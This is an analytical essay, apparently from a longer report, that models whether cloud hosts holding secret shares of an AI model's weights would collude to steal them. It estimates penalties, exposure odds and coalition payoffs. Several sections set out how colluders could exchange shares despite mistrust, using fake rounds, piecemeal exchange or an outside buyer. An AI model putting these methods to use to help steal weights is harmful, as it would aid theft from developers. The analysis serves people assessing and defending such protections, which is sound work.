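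Penalties can be far below the maximum. In 2018 the US Justice Department charged UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, over the theft of trade secrets from its American competitor Micron. The department valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion and said the maximum fine exceeded $20 billion. In 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to a reduced charge, agreed to help prosecutors and paid $60 million. A host that made a similar plea deal might also pay much less than the maximum fine.

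The host's own part in the theft also has to be clear. If a few employees copied the share, the host could present itself as another victim, and its loss might be closer to that of a negligent provider.

### Why customers might stay

Switching costs are the money and effort a customer must spend to move to another provider. A company that has built its systems on one cloud may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and pay to move its data. It may also have committed to years of spending. In an investigation of cloud services completed in 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year.

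The cost of switching providers limits how much a host loses when customers stop trusting it. A retailer that runs its warehouses on a host's cloud might be appalled to learn that the host had stolen an AI model, and still conclude that moving would cost more than staying. It might also see little risk to itself, since its stock records are worth far less to the host than a frontier model. In a market with only a few large providers, customers have few alternatives, and fewer still if two of those providers colluded.

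AI developers could leave a cloud provider more easily than most customers could. Anthropic, for example, already divides its computing between Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Developers also have the most to fear from a host that steals models. The running example already subtracts the host's profit from serving the developer it robbed, so L has to include only the business of other developers, which could be worth several times as much. The loss might also grow slowly as new customers chose other providers.

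### A range for L

Applying the studies' percentages to a host worth $1 trillion gives a first estimate of its losses. The largest cloud companies are worth more, so the same percentages would mean larger losses for them.

| Evidence | Average fall | Loss for a host worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, all attacks, three days | 0.30% | $3 billion |
| Kamiya and colleagues, loss of personal data, three days | 0.84% | $8 billion |
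| Maréchal and colleagues, data breaches | 1.3% | $13 billion |
| Cavusoglu and colleagues, early internet breaches, two days | 2.1% | $21 billion |
| *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, seven days | 3.07% | $31 billion |
| Clare and Coggeshall, about one year | 4.86% | $49 billion |

The last row deserves the least weight, because many other things can affect a company's value in a year. The figures in the other rows may also be too high for a very large company with many businesses. Microsoft and Amazon barely suffered from their breaches, and Amazon's market value depends on retail and advertising as well as its cloud. On the other hand, the figures may be too low for a company caught stealing, since every company in the table was the victim.

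Adding up the likely costs of a theft gives a second estimate of L. In the running example, each colluder gains $3 billion. At the low end, a court orders each colluder to hand over that gain and no customers leave, so L is $3 billion.

Suppose instead that the court triples the award to $9 billion each and that some customers leave. A cloud business that earns $40 billion a year, about what Amazon's earned in 2024, would lose $1.28 billion a year if its profit fell by 3.2%. This is the figure Kamiya and colleagues found for yearly sales growth. For simplicity, the example treats it as a single drop in sales and assumes that profit falls in proportion. If the drop lasted five years, the lost profit would be worth about $5 billion today at the yearly discount factor of 0.9, and L would be about $14 billion.

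At the high end, the host also pays the maximum criminal fine, three times its $3 billion gain, and never recovers the lost business. Losing that profit permanently costs the host 1.28 / (1 − 0.9) = $12.8 billion. Adding $9 billion in damages and the $9 billion fine brings L to about $31 billion. L could be higher if governments stopped buying from the host or if other AI developers left together.

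A defensible range for a large cloud company's loss is therefore about $3 billion to $30 billion. The illustrative $20 billion is in the upper half of this range and would require either severe penalties or a lasting loss of customers. A cautious developer would also test its arrangement with L = $5 billion, since the UMC case and the providers' quick recoveries make a small loss quite possible. Whether even a $20 billion loss would deter a host also depends on how likely the host is to be exposed.

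The $20 billion figure is too high for a smaller host, because shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. A host worth as much as Hugging Face ($12.93 billion) could lose at most that much, including its future hosting profit. A specialist cloud company worth $4 billion would risk little more than the $3 billion it stood to gain. A developer that gives shares of the weights to small hosts in order to spread them among more companies may be choosing the hosts with the least to lose.

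## When future business keeps hosts honest

A host that colludes risks losing its future hosting profit and suffering L, the wider loss that follows exposure. If these losses are large enough and exposure is likely enough, even a purely self-interested host will stay honest.

### The condition for one host

Let V be the value today of a host's hosting profit from next year onwards. With the running example's M = $1 billion a year and δ = 0.9,

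V = δM + δ²M + δ³M + … = δM / (1 − δ) = 0.9 / 0.1 = $9 billion

The host earns this year's profit whether it colludes or not, so only later profit matters. An honest host keeps V. A colluding host gains G, keeps V with probability 1 − p, and loses L with probability p. Colluding therefore changes its expected wealth by

G + (1 − p)V − pL − V = G − p(L + V)

Honesty pays if p(L + V) is at least G. In the running example, p must be at least 3/29, or about 10%. The table changes one or two of the illustrative figures at a time and keeps G at $3 billion.

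| Case | V | Lowest p that deters | Net gain from colluding at p = 5% | Net gain at p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | $9 billion | 10.3% | $1.55 billion | −$1.35 billion |
| L = $5 billion | $9 billion | 21.4% | $2.30 billion | $0.90 billion |
| M = $0.2 billion a year | $1.8 billion | 13.8% | $1.91 billion | −$0.27 billion |
| M = $3 billion a year | $27 billion | 6.4% | $0.65 billion | −$4.05 billion |
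| δ = 0.8 | $4 billion | 12.5% | $1.80 billion | −$0.60 billion |
| Last year of the contract | 0 | 15% | $2.00 billion | 0 |
| Last year, and L = $5 billion | 0 | 60% | $2.75 billion | $2.25 billion |

The required p rises in proportion to G, so a copy worth $6 billion to each colluder would need a p of about 21%.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gave the standard account of how the threat of lost business can enforce a promise. In its model, a firm promises high quality that buyers can't check before paying. No court enforces the promise, but buyers tell one another about bad goods and never return to a firm that cheated them. The firm stays honest only if its future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. In a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers the cost, so the firm has no future profit to lose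 and always cheats, even though every buyer will find out. Buyers who want quality therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to protection money.

Their buyers always find out, which amounts to p = 1. Secret collusion makes the necessary premium much larger. If a host had only its hosting profit to lose (L = 0) and p were 10%, V would have to be $30 billion, or a profit of about $3.3 billion a year. The developer would pay three hosts $10 billion a year to protect a copy worth $6 billion to the pair that stole it. Hosting fees can add to a host's other reasons for honesty, but relying on fees alone would be very expensive.

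Only profit that the host couldn't replace belongs in V. Klein and Leffler leave out any cost that a firm can recover by using its assets elsewhere, and the same reasoning applies to a cloud company with scarce AI chips. If the company could rent its chips to another developer and still earn 80% of its old profit, the relevant M would be $0.2 billion, as in the third row. Equipment useful only for the developer's protocol would have the opposite effect, because the host would lose its investment along with the contract.

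### How likely exposure would have to be

Modellers have no data on collusion between hosts, so they borrow estimates from studies of other secret agreements. In *TEE-BFT*, Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou (2025) modelled cloud providers that run trusted hardware for a blockchain and could steal its secrets if enough of them cooperated. They set the chance of detection at 15%, based on Bryant and Eckard's estimate that price-fixing cartels have a 13–17% chance of being caught each year. That estimate comes from 184 cartels that US authorities convicted, so it leaves out undetected cartels. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) tried to correct for this with a method ecologists use to count animals they can't see, and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of firms in cartels.

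At 15%, both hosts in the running example would stay honest. But Shamis and colleagues, of Subzero Labs, also assume that an exposed provider loses $135 billion, or 7.5% of a market value of $1.8 trillion. With L that large, a p of about 2% would deter a host. Most event studies of breaches found that market value fell by 0.3–3% within days, so a developer shouldn't count on a loss of this size.

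In the same model, the risk can grow with the number of colluders. If each runs an independent risk of 5.3%, two colluders together face 10.3%, almost exactly the point at which the hosts in the running example become indifferent, and three face 15%. Raising k from 2 to 3 would then increase the risk to 15% and also cut each colluder's share of the $6 billion to $2 billion, at which a p of 6.9% would be enough to deter them. The risks probably aren't independent, though, since one leaked message could expose the whole group.

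### When the contract is about to end

In the last year of a contract, V is zero and the required p rises from about 10% to 15%. Klein and Leffler explain why a known last period can also lead to cheating in earlier ones. A firm cheats in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and stop paying for quality in that period, which leaves the firm with no future sales to protect in the period before, so it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the arrangement fails from the start.

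Suppose p is 12% in the running example. A host with an endless contract stays honest, but a host in its last year does not, because its expected loss from exposure is only 12% of $20 billion, or $2.4 billion. It would need at least eight more years of hosting to make honesty worthwhile. If the developer stopped sharing weights eight years before the end, it would only move the last year earlier. If p is 15% or more, L alone deters the host and this unravelling never starts. A fixed end date therefore matters most when exposure is moderately likely.

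An uncertain end date helps keep a host honest, because a host that might win a renewal still has future profit to lose. If the contract has an 80% chance of continuing each year, the host values the next year's profit at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its face value. V is then about $2.6 billion and the required p is 13.3%.

A departing host may also keep a copy of its share. The developer could give the remaining hosts new shares that can't be combined with the old ones, but this works only if those hosts delete their old shares, and a host that plans to collude wouldn't. The departed host could therefore still help steal the old model for as long as it is valuable, and it no longer has any hosting profit to lose.

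### A leak that keeps paying

Hosts who collude once to copy a model can earn money from the copy for months. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, works out how large a penalty has to be to deter this kind of collusion. Its main example is a blockchain whose users encrypt their transactions so that nobody can trade ahead of them. A committee of n members holds shares of the decryption key, and any k of them can decrypt the transactions together. They are supposed to wait until the order of the transactions is fixed. If k of them sell the key early, the buyer can read every later batch encrypted with it.

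The model divides time into rounds. Early access to round r is worth vᵣ to the coalition, and a leak in round t opens a certain set of rounds, starting with t. The coalition pays a one-time penalty F when it leaks. Everyone learns of the leak, and the members who leaked take no further part. The central theorem is that a coalition stays honest if and only if F covers the largest discounted value that any one leak can reach:

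F ≥ Λₜ for every round t, where Λₜ is the sum of δ^(r − t) · vᵣ over all the rounds r that the leak opens

The proof is short because a coalition can leak only once, so its only choice is when to leak. A leak in round t is worth Λₜ − F at that time. If F is at least as large as every Λₜ, no leak is profitable. If some Λₜ is larger than F, the coalition can profit by behaving honestly until round t and then leaking.

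The size of the penalty depends mainly on how many rounds one leaked key opens. Suppose there are T rounds, each worth $1, with no discounting. If the same key works in every round, leaking it at the start earns $T, so the penalty must be at least $T. If each round has its own key, which opens only that round, a penalty of $1 is enough. A committee that sets a $1 penalty but uses a permanent key has therefore set the penalty too low by a factor of T.

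In an example from Lin and colleagues, each round is worth $50,000 and δ is 0.95. The penalty must be $1 million if the key works forever, about $185,000 if it works for four rounds, and $50,000 if it works for one. An uncertain fine counts at its average value, so a 40% chance of a $500,000 fine is equivalent to $200,000. This is enough for the four-round key but only a fifth of what the permanent key requires.

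The paper also shows how much each member should have at stake. If every member faces the same expected penalty d, and a coalition of m members can gain λₘ in total, then

d = the largest value of λₘ / m, for m from k to n

In the running example, two colluding hosts gain $6 billion, or $3 billion each. If the third host joined without adding any value, each would gain only $2 billion, so the required d is still the $3 billion needed to deter a pair. This is the one-host condition again, with d equal to p(L + V). But three colluders might earn more because no honest host would be left to notice the collusion. If they could earn $12 billion together, d would have to be $4 billion.

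The hosts' penalties can also be unequal, as long as every coalition's combined penalty covers its gain. Suppose one of the three hosts is a small company worth $10 billion. At p = 10%, its expected loss can't exceed $1 billion. Each large host would then need an expected loss of $5 billion, since either could pay the small one to collude with it. At the same p, each large host's actual loss would have to be $50 billion, far more than the $29 billion in the running example.

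### New releases as fresh secrets

Stolen weights are like the permanent key in that a copied model never stops working. If the pair's $1.25 billion a month never faded, it would be worth $125 billion. Each colluder's half would be more than twice the $29 billion it could lose, so even the certainty of exposure would not deter it.

Each new release protects the developer somewhat as a new key would, because the shares of one model don't reveal the weights of the next. If a copy kept its full value for a year and lost all of it when the next model came out, it would be worth $14.2 billion to the pair, and p would have to be about 24%. In the running example, where the copy's value fades steadily by 20% a month, the copy is worth $6 billion and the required p falls to 10%.

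The comparison with changing keys is imperfect because an old model, unlike a replaced encryption key, still works and loses value only as better models appear. If the new release is only a small update, the old copy may lose little value.

Timing matters here, as it does in the theorem, because a copy is most valuable on the day of release. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter collusion when the developer launches its best model. A penalty based on a copy's average value over quiet and busy months would be too low. The danger would be greatest at a major launch near the end of a host's contract.

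Shamis and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion for blockchains because colluders there need time to profit. A group that secretly learns traders' plans has to keep exploiting them. If it can extract only about 6% of the value in the system before someone reacts, as Shamis and colleagues assume, five providers could protect roughly $1.2 trillion. Hosts that pool their shares, however, get the entire AI model at once. Discovery might stop them from selling its answers, but nobody could take back a copy they had already passed to a buyer.

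### Pooling that nobody notices

Lin and colleagues assume that every successful leak becomes public and ends the leakers' role. But hosts that pool shares covertly keep their contracts, receive shares of the next release and can pool those too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that unidentified leakers would also receive the replacement keys. If those leakers paid only one penalty for all their leaks, changing the keys would bring no benefit.

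How much this weakens deterrence depends on whether each theft carries its own risk. Suppose a new model comes out every year and each copy is worth $3 billion to each colluder. If every theft brings a fresh chance of exposure, the required p is still 3/29, because if one theft is unprofitable, so is a series of them. If all the risk comes with the first theft, each host is choosing between honesty and a stream of thefts worth $30 billion, and the required p rises to about 54%. The real figure would probably lie between the two, since the second theft could use the same people and route as the first, but more years give those people more chances to talk.

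Time can also help the developer, because an employee might reveal a theft years later. Lin and colleagues include a version of their model in which the risk of exposure continues from round to round. In the running example, deterring a single theft that could come to light only in its first year takes a 10.3% chance of exposure. A constant risk of 2.6% a year would be enough if it lasted five years, and 1.1% a year if it never ended. These figures assume that a late discovery would cost the host as much as an early one, but a court or the host's customers may care less about the theft of a five-year-old model.

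### How repetition helps colluders

A long relationship gives the hosts more to lose if the developer catches them, but it also makes it easier for them to collude. Two colluders need to trust each other not to sell extra copies, attract attention or confess. If they collude only once, neither loses future gains by breaking its promise, but if they expect to pool their shares of every new release, each can punish a betrayal by refusing to pool the next one.

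Hosts would often be unsure whether a promise had been broken. Green and Porter (1984) studied this problem in cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms in their model agree to limit production to keep prices high, but each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price may fall because someone cheated or because demand was weak. The firms can still cooperate if a low enough price triggers a period of ordinary competition, after which they return to the agreement. This threat deters cheating, but weak demand sometimes sets off a price war when nobody has cheated.

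Two hosts could do the same with stolen models. Suppose each gains $3 billion a year from the arrangement, and they end it for good if a suspiciously similar product appears. Ignoring the risk that the developer exposes them, the arrangement is worth $30 billion to each host if there are no false alarms, and about $15.8 billion if there is a 10% chance of one each year.

Suppose one host could secretly sell an extra copy for $2 billion. If this raised the chance of a breakup from 10% to 60%, the host would lose about $7.1 billion in expected future gains, so it would keep its promise. If it could hide the sale well enough to raise the chance only to 20%, it would lose only about $1.4 billion, so it would cheat. Colluders therefore have more trouble enforcing a bargain when outcomes are hard to interpret.

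But trust between colluders doesn't help them if theft is unprofitable. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026), a preprint on researchers who trade favourable peer reviews, shows that repeated contact can sustain such deals only while the chance of detection is low. Once the expected sanction exceeds the net benefit of a favourable review, the deal fails however patient the researchers are. The hosts face the same limit at p = 3/29 if each theft carries a new risk of detection.

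### Suspicion without proof

A developer also has to interpret unclear signs. It might notice that a competing model has familiar abilities, but the competitor could have trained on the original's outputs or simply done good research. In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of copying American models by training on their outputs. According to the newsletter Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, nobody outside knew how much of Kimi's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' ingenuity. The same uncertainty could conceal a host's sale of weights to a competitor.

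The developer could end contracts on suspicion, without waiting for proof. Suppose an honest host has a 5% chance of being dropped each year, and colluding raises that chance to 40%. Colluding then costs a host about $2.2 billion in lost business on average. The remaining $0.8 billion of deterrence has to come from L, which requires a 4.1% chance that someone proves the theft, compared with 10.3% without the policy.

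The false alarms make every contract less valuable to an honest host, and if they became common, the hosts would have little future business left to protect. The developer also can't tell from a suspicious product which two of the three hosts pooled their shares. Dropping all three would punish at least one honest company, and the developer would have to find new hosts and hand shares to them.

### The absence of known thefts

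Large cloud companies already run complete frontier models for developers, and none is publicly known to have stolen one. In the running example, a single host with a complete model would keep the whole $6 billion, so p, the probability of exposure, would have to be about 21% to deter it. Cloud companies may have refrained because they consider exposure at least that likely, or because they expect to lose more than $29 billion if exposed. Trusted hardware might also have stopped them, or they might not want to steal.

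Thefts may also have happened without anyone noticing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If the same were true of model thefts, there would be a 30% chance that three thefts all stayed hidden. If each theft had only a 10% chance of being detected, that figure would be 73%. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against dozens of thefts, but weak evidence against two or three.

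Both readings could be partly true. Davies and Ormosi estimated that deterrence prevents at least twice as much cartel harm as detection removes, and that undetected harm is at least twice detected harm. Dyck and colleagues could estimate hidden fraud because the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that had already begun. No comparable search of cloud companies for copied weights is publicly known.

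## Rational secret sharing and whether colluding hosts can trust each other

Suppose two hosts in the running example have decided that stealing the model is worth the risk. They still have to exchange shares, and neither wants to go first. A host that receives its partner's share first could rebuild the model, withhold its own share, and keep the whole gain. The partner couldn't sue, because courts don't enforce agreements to steal.

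Cryptographers have studied this kind of exchange as rational secret sharing, but with the opposite aim, since they want the parties to rebuild the secret. Halpern and Teague (2004) started the field with *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, which replaced the usual honest and dishonest parties with self-interested ones. Each party mainly wants to learn the secret and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to learn it.

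### Why each host would withhold its share

In the running example, two successful colluders gain $3 billion each, and a host with the only copy would gain the full $6 billion. The table lists host A's gain first and host B's second, and excludes the risk of exposure.

| | B sends its share | B withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| A sends its share | $3 billion, $3 billion | 0, $6 billion |
| A withholds it | $6 billion, 0 | 0, 0 |

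Each host must choose before seeing what the other has done. If B sends, A gains $6 billion by withholding and only $3 billion by sending. If B withholds, A gets nothing either way. Withholding is never worse for A and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates sending. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and the theft fails, even though both would have profited from it.

The problem is milder when all three hosts take part, because one host that withholds its share can't deprive the other two of the model. A plan in which all three send their shares is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Halpern and Teague still regard such a plan as unstable, because a host loses nothing by withholding, and if a second host also withholds, those two get the model and the one that sent its share does not. Including a third host protects the colluders if one of them withholds, but the third host also takes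 part of the gain.

### Why a known last round stops the exchange

Hosts might try to build trust by spreading the exchange over many rounds. This fails if they know which round is the last, because no host has a reason to send anything in that round when no later message can reward it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. A hosting contract with a fixed end date unravels in the same way, but here the unravelling protects the model by preventing the exchange.

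Halpern and Teague proved that no exchange with a known maximum length can work for parties with these preferences. Their proof is much harder than the argument above, because at each step they have to show that the choices being compared haven't already been ruled out. They extended the result to parties who exchange their own secrets, and noted that every protocol they could find for such exchanges had a known maximum length.

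### Rounds that are usually fake

The remedy is to hide which round is last. In Halpern and Teague's version for 3-of-3 sharing, each party secretly tosses a coin that lands heads with probability h. The parties jointly compute whether the number of heads is odd, without revealing the individual tosses. If it is odd, every party that tossed heads sends its share.

With three heads, all three parties send their shares and everyone learns the secret. With one head, one party sends its share and nobody learns anything. With two heads or none, nobody sends. After an unsuccessful attempt, the dealer (whoever split the secret) issues fresh shares and the parties try again. If a party withholds a share it should have sent, the others stop for good.

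A party that is supposed to send knows that either all three coins landed heads or only its own did. The chance that it was all three is

h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

Three hosts sharing $6 billion would each get $2 billion from a completed exchange. With h = 1/3, a host that withheld its share would have a 20% chance of getting the full $6 billion and an 80% chance of getting nothing, for an average of $1.2 billion. The drawback is that the exchange takes an average of 5/h³ rounds of messages, or 135 for this value of h.

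Gordon and Katz (2006) present a simpler method in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*. In each round, the dealer gives out shares of the real secret with probability q and shares of a fake value otherwise. The parties can recognise a fake only after combining their shares. A party that withholds its share learns the secret alone if the round is real, but if the round is fake, its partner never sends again and it learns nothing.

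A party that always sends will eventually learn the secret together with its partner. Let "both" be its payoff in that case, "alone" its payoff if only it learns the secret, and "neither" its payoff if nobody does. Sending is better than withholding if

both > q · alone + (1 − q) · neither

which rearranges to

q < (both − neither) / (alone − neither)

In the running example, the limit is (3 − 0) / (6 − 0), or 50%. If one round in ten is real, withholding is worth $0.6 billion on average, compared with $3 billion for patience, and the exchange takes ten rounds on average.

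The risk of exposure lowers the limit on q but does not remove it. At p = 5%, a shared copy is worth $1.55 billion to each colluder, and a sole copy is worth $4.55 billion. If a failed attempt costs nothing, q has to stay below 34%.

To choose q, the hosts need some idea of how much a sole copy would be worth to the other. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* proves that with two parties, no single protocol works for all payoffs, although one does for larger groups. Hosts that keep their finances secret from each other can still collude, because they don't need exact figures if they choose a very low q. If one round in 100 is real, cheating is profitable only if a sole copy is worth more than $300 billion. The only drawback for them is that a lower q requires more rounds.

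### Two parties and messages sent in turn

Halpern and Teague claimed that their remedy couldn't work for 2-of-2 sharing. This would have mattered a great deal for 2-of-3 sharing among hosts, where two colluders are enough to reconstruct the weights and face the same problem. Gordon and Katz disproved the claim with the method above. They found no error in the proof, but it assumed that the dealer always hands out valid shares of the real secret, and the dealer in their method usually doesn't.

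Both methods need the dealer to return for every attempt. For a stolen model the dealer is the developer, who would refuse to help. Gordon and Katz also showed that the parties can replace the dealer by producing the real and fake shares themselves with secure multi-party computation. Hosts that serve a model on shares already run such computations together, although repeating one over all the weights could be very slow.

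Requiring both parties to send at the same moment is a harder condition to meet, because messages on an ordinary network arrive one after the other. If each party can wait to see the other's message, both wait and neither sends. Kol and Naor (2008) were the first to analyze this case. In *Games For Exchanging Information*, they prove that two parties who each want to be the only one to learn the secret have no exact Nash equilibrium in which both learn it. They instead use an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no party can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

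Their dealer gives each party a list of disguised candidate secrets, with one list shorter than the other. Neither party knows whose list is shorter. They reveal their entries step by step, and the real secret is the first entry that appears only on the longer list. The party with the longer list can't tell which entry that will be, so it has to keep revealing them. The other party knows when its list has run out, but it can't learn the secret until its partner reveals the next entry. When it then stays silent, its partner learns that the last entry was the real one. To hide this by inventing another entry, it would have to guess an authentication code, and ε reflects the tiny chance of guessing correctly.

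Later work removed other limits. *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* (Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache, 2010) points out that the number of rounds in Kol and Naor's scheme grows in proportion to the number of possible secrets. A single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, so the scheme would be unworkable for a model's weights. The paper's protocols use ordinary one-to-one connections and don't need simultaneous messages. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (Dani, Movahedi and Saia, 2012) describes mechanisms that achieve an exact Nash equilibrium for three or more parties without simultaneous messages.

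Two colluding hosts couldn't use Kol and Naor's scheme directly, because the developer gives them ordinary shares rather than lists of unequal length. Kol and Naor also prove that when shares have a bounded size and the dealer gives no further help, two such parties have no exact equilibrium, even if they send their messages simultaneously. The hosts would have to create the uncertainty themselves with cryptography, which can in principle be broken.

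### Whether the equilibria survive real cryptography

An exchange with a random number of rounds has no fixed end, so it could in theory last long enough for a party to break the encryption used in the first round. That party would then have no reason to cooperate. Kol and Naor argue that this point acts as a last round, so cooperation also fails in each earlier round, back to the first. The chance of the exchange lasting that long is minuscule, but backward induction applies however small it is.

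Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, propose a test that ignores such remote events. The test compares a party's average payoff over many plays in which it follows the plan with its average over many plays in which it deviates. The number of plays has to be feasible for a real computer, so a lucky guess of a long key will almost certainly not occur in any of them or affect the comparison. If no deviation looks noticeably better, the plan is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. Psomas and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium under perfect cryptography becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real protocols replace the perfect ones, provided that the real ones are secure against any single party that deviates.

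Psomas and colleagues apply the test to Halpern and Teague's coin protocol with h = 1/3, but stop it after a fixed number of rounds. This version passes the new test, although Halpern and Teague's theorem rules it out. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/27, so the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The stopped version still fails the older ε-Nash test, but only because Psomas and colleagues let the value of the secret grow exponentially with the length of the key. Two hosts have a fixed $6 billion at stake, so the chance to cheat in round 1,000 would be worth far less than a cent to them.

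Two companies seem unlikely to give up $3 billion each over that fraction of a cent, even if a strict game theorist could argue that the unravelling starts there. The impossibility result therefore gives a developer little practical protection against hosts that can run one of these protocols. The theorem of Psomas and colleagues covers only deviations by one party at a time, so it can help show whether one colluder would cheat the other, but not whether the hosts would agree to pool their shares in the first place.

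### Whether one host minds the other having a copy

These protocols are meant to help parties who mistrust each other reconstruct a secret, which is what a developer wants to prevent. Mistrust between the hosts protects the weights, and every protocol that overcomes it weakens that protection. But this mistrust depends on the assumption that each host wants to be the only one with the model. Kol and Naor note that if nobody tries to stop others from learning the secret, the problem is trivial, because everyone sends their shares.

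How well the assumption fits stolen weights depends on what the hosts would do with them. Two hosts that secretly sold the model to the same customers would take business from each other, while two that used it only for their own research would hardly affect each other. The table keeps the value of a shared copy at $3 billion for each host and varies the illustrative value of a sole copy.

| Value of a sole copy | Extra gain from cheating the partner | Limit on q |
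|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (the hosts' uses don't overlap) | 0 | None |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | 75% |
| $6 billion (running example) | $3 billion | 50% |
| $12 billion (the hosts undercut each other's prices) | $9 billion | 25% |

In the first row, the hosts need no special protocol. Even in the last row, they need only about four rounds on average if q is just below the limit. A developer could make mistrust more likely by choosing hosts that compete for the same customers, but competition alone wouldn't stop two hosts that knew how to manage the exchange.

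A host may also worry that a careless partner will get both of them caught. If the partner's use of its copy raised p from 5% to 8%, the host's expected loss would rise by $0.87 billion. But a partner that has been cheated may be more dangerous than a careless one, because it knows about the theft and has gained nothing from it.

### Checking a share before trusting it

A host could pretend to cooperate but send a false share. Halpern and Teague assume that the dealer authenticates the shares, and Gordon and Katz have the dealer sign them, so that a false one is easy to spot. A developer might sign its shares for an innocent reason, such as letting hosts detect damaged files, but the signatures would also help colluding hosts check each other's shares.

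Without signatures, checking a piece is harder. In the earlier example of splitting the number 17, host A holds the pieces 25 and 40, and host B holds 40 and 52. A can check B's 40 against its own, but it can't check the 52, which is the piece it needs. Only host C has another copy of the 52, which A could compare with B's if C joined the collusion.

A could also rebuild the model and see whether it works, but by then it may already have sent its own share. A crude fake would produce nonsense, but small errors would be harder to notice, because a small error in a share causes only a small error in the weight. A partner could therefore deliver a slightly damaged model and keep the good one, though A might notice that its copy scored worse on public benchmarks than the original. *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* identifies a similar weakness in the protocols known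 at the time that didn't need simultaneous messages. In all of them, one party could make the others accept a wrong value.

### Exchanging a model in pieces

The hosts could also exchange their shares a little at a time and stop at the first sign of cheating. Suppose they divide the model into 100 equal parts and take turns. A cheated host is then never more than one part behind. If it could repair a model with 1% of the weights missing for $50 million, cheating in the last turn would cost it at most that much, and its partner would gain little by withholding the last part. If the model were useless until complete, the last part would be worth the full $3 billion, and the hosts would face the same problem as if they exchanged their shares all at once.

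Neural networks seem closer to the first case. Developers routinely round off or remove some of a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, so a copy with a few gaps would probably keep much of its value. Halpern and Teague's broader theorem allows for payoffs from partial information, and under it cooperation still unravels if the hosts know when the exchange will end. But the gain from cheating at the end may be so small that ordinary considerations outweigh it, including the wish to work together again. Two hosts that expected to pool their shares of a new model every year would each have about $27 billion of later gains to lose, far more than the extra $3 billion from cheating once.

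Hosts can avoid much of this problem by selling to an outside buyer. Each delivers its share to the buyer for money, so neither has to trust the other with a copy. Both still have to trust the buyer to pay and to keep quiet afterwards.

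## How colluding hosts would form a coalition and divide the gain

Two hosts that have found a way to exchange shares safely still have to agree on who takes part and how much each member gets. Cooperative game theory offers a way to work out which divisions of the gain would last, starting from what each possible group could gain by acting together.

### Dividing a fixed prize

A simple game is one in which every coalition either wins or loses. In k-of-n sharing, a coalition of hosts wins if it has at least k members. Suppose for now that any winning coalition, whatever its size, has the running example's $6 billion to divide and faces no risk of exposure.

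A veto player is one that belongs to every winning coalition. Every host is a veto player in 2-of-2 and 3-of-3 sharing, but no host is in 2-of-3 sharing, because any two hosts can form a winning coalition without the third.

The core is the set of divisions in which no coalition could get more for its members by breaking away. In 2-of-2 sharing, a host that breaks away gets nothing, so every division of the prize is in the core, even one that gives $5.9 billion to one host and $0.1 billion to the other. The same is true in 3-of-3 sharing, where even a pair gets nothing on its own.

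In 2-of-3 sharing the core is empty. Let a, b and c be the amounts, in billions of dollars, that hosts A, B and C receive. To have no reason to break away, each pair must already have $6 billion:

a + b ≥ 6, b + c ≥ 6, a + c ≥ 6

Adding the three conditions counts each host's payoff twice, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 18. The hosts would need at least $9 billion in total, but they have only $6 billion. The excluded host can therefore always offer one of the other two more than it currently gets. If A and B agree on $3 billion each, C can offer A $4 billion and keep $2 billion. B then has nothing, so it can offer C $3 billion and keep $3 billion, which leaves A needing a new partner.

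The Shapley value divides the prize according to how much each host contributes on average. If the hosts join one at a time and the host that completes a winning coalition gets the whole prize, a host's Shapley value is its average prize over all possible joining orders.

| Sharing | Veto players | Core | Shapley value of each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | Both hosts | Every division | $3 billion |
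| 2-of-3 | None | Empty | $2 billion |
| 3-of-3 | All three hosts | Every division | $2 billion |

In 2-of-3 sharing, the $2 billion is each host's average gain, which may not match what any host receives. Each host has a two-in-three chance of being in the pair that forms, and each member of that pair gets $3 billion.

An empty core gives the developer little protection. It means that a better offer could break up any pair, but every host would still rather be in some pair than in none. Once A and B have exchanged shares, both have the model and C's offer comes too late. Hosts also have reasons to hurry, since a month of haggling would cost a pair about $1.2 billion if the copy lost a fifth of its value, and every host they approached would learn of the plan. Two hosts that already trust each other might therefore never ask the third.

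### When every member gets a copy

Unlike a sum of money, a stolen model doesn't have to be divided, because every member can have a full copy. If the hosts' uses don't overlap, a copy might be worth $3 billion to each of them, however many had one. Three hosts would then gain $9 billion together, exactly the amount the core requires. A division of $3 billion each would be stable, because no pair could do better by leaving out the third host. Hosts that don't compete with one another are therefore most likely to settle on a lasting agreement.

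Suppose instead that A, B and C would all sell the model to the same customers, and that a third copy would cut each copy's value from $3 billion to $1.8 billion. Letting C in would cost A and B a combined $2.4 billion. C could pay at most $1.8 billion to join, so A and B would do better to exclude it.

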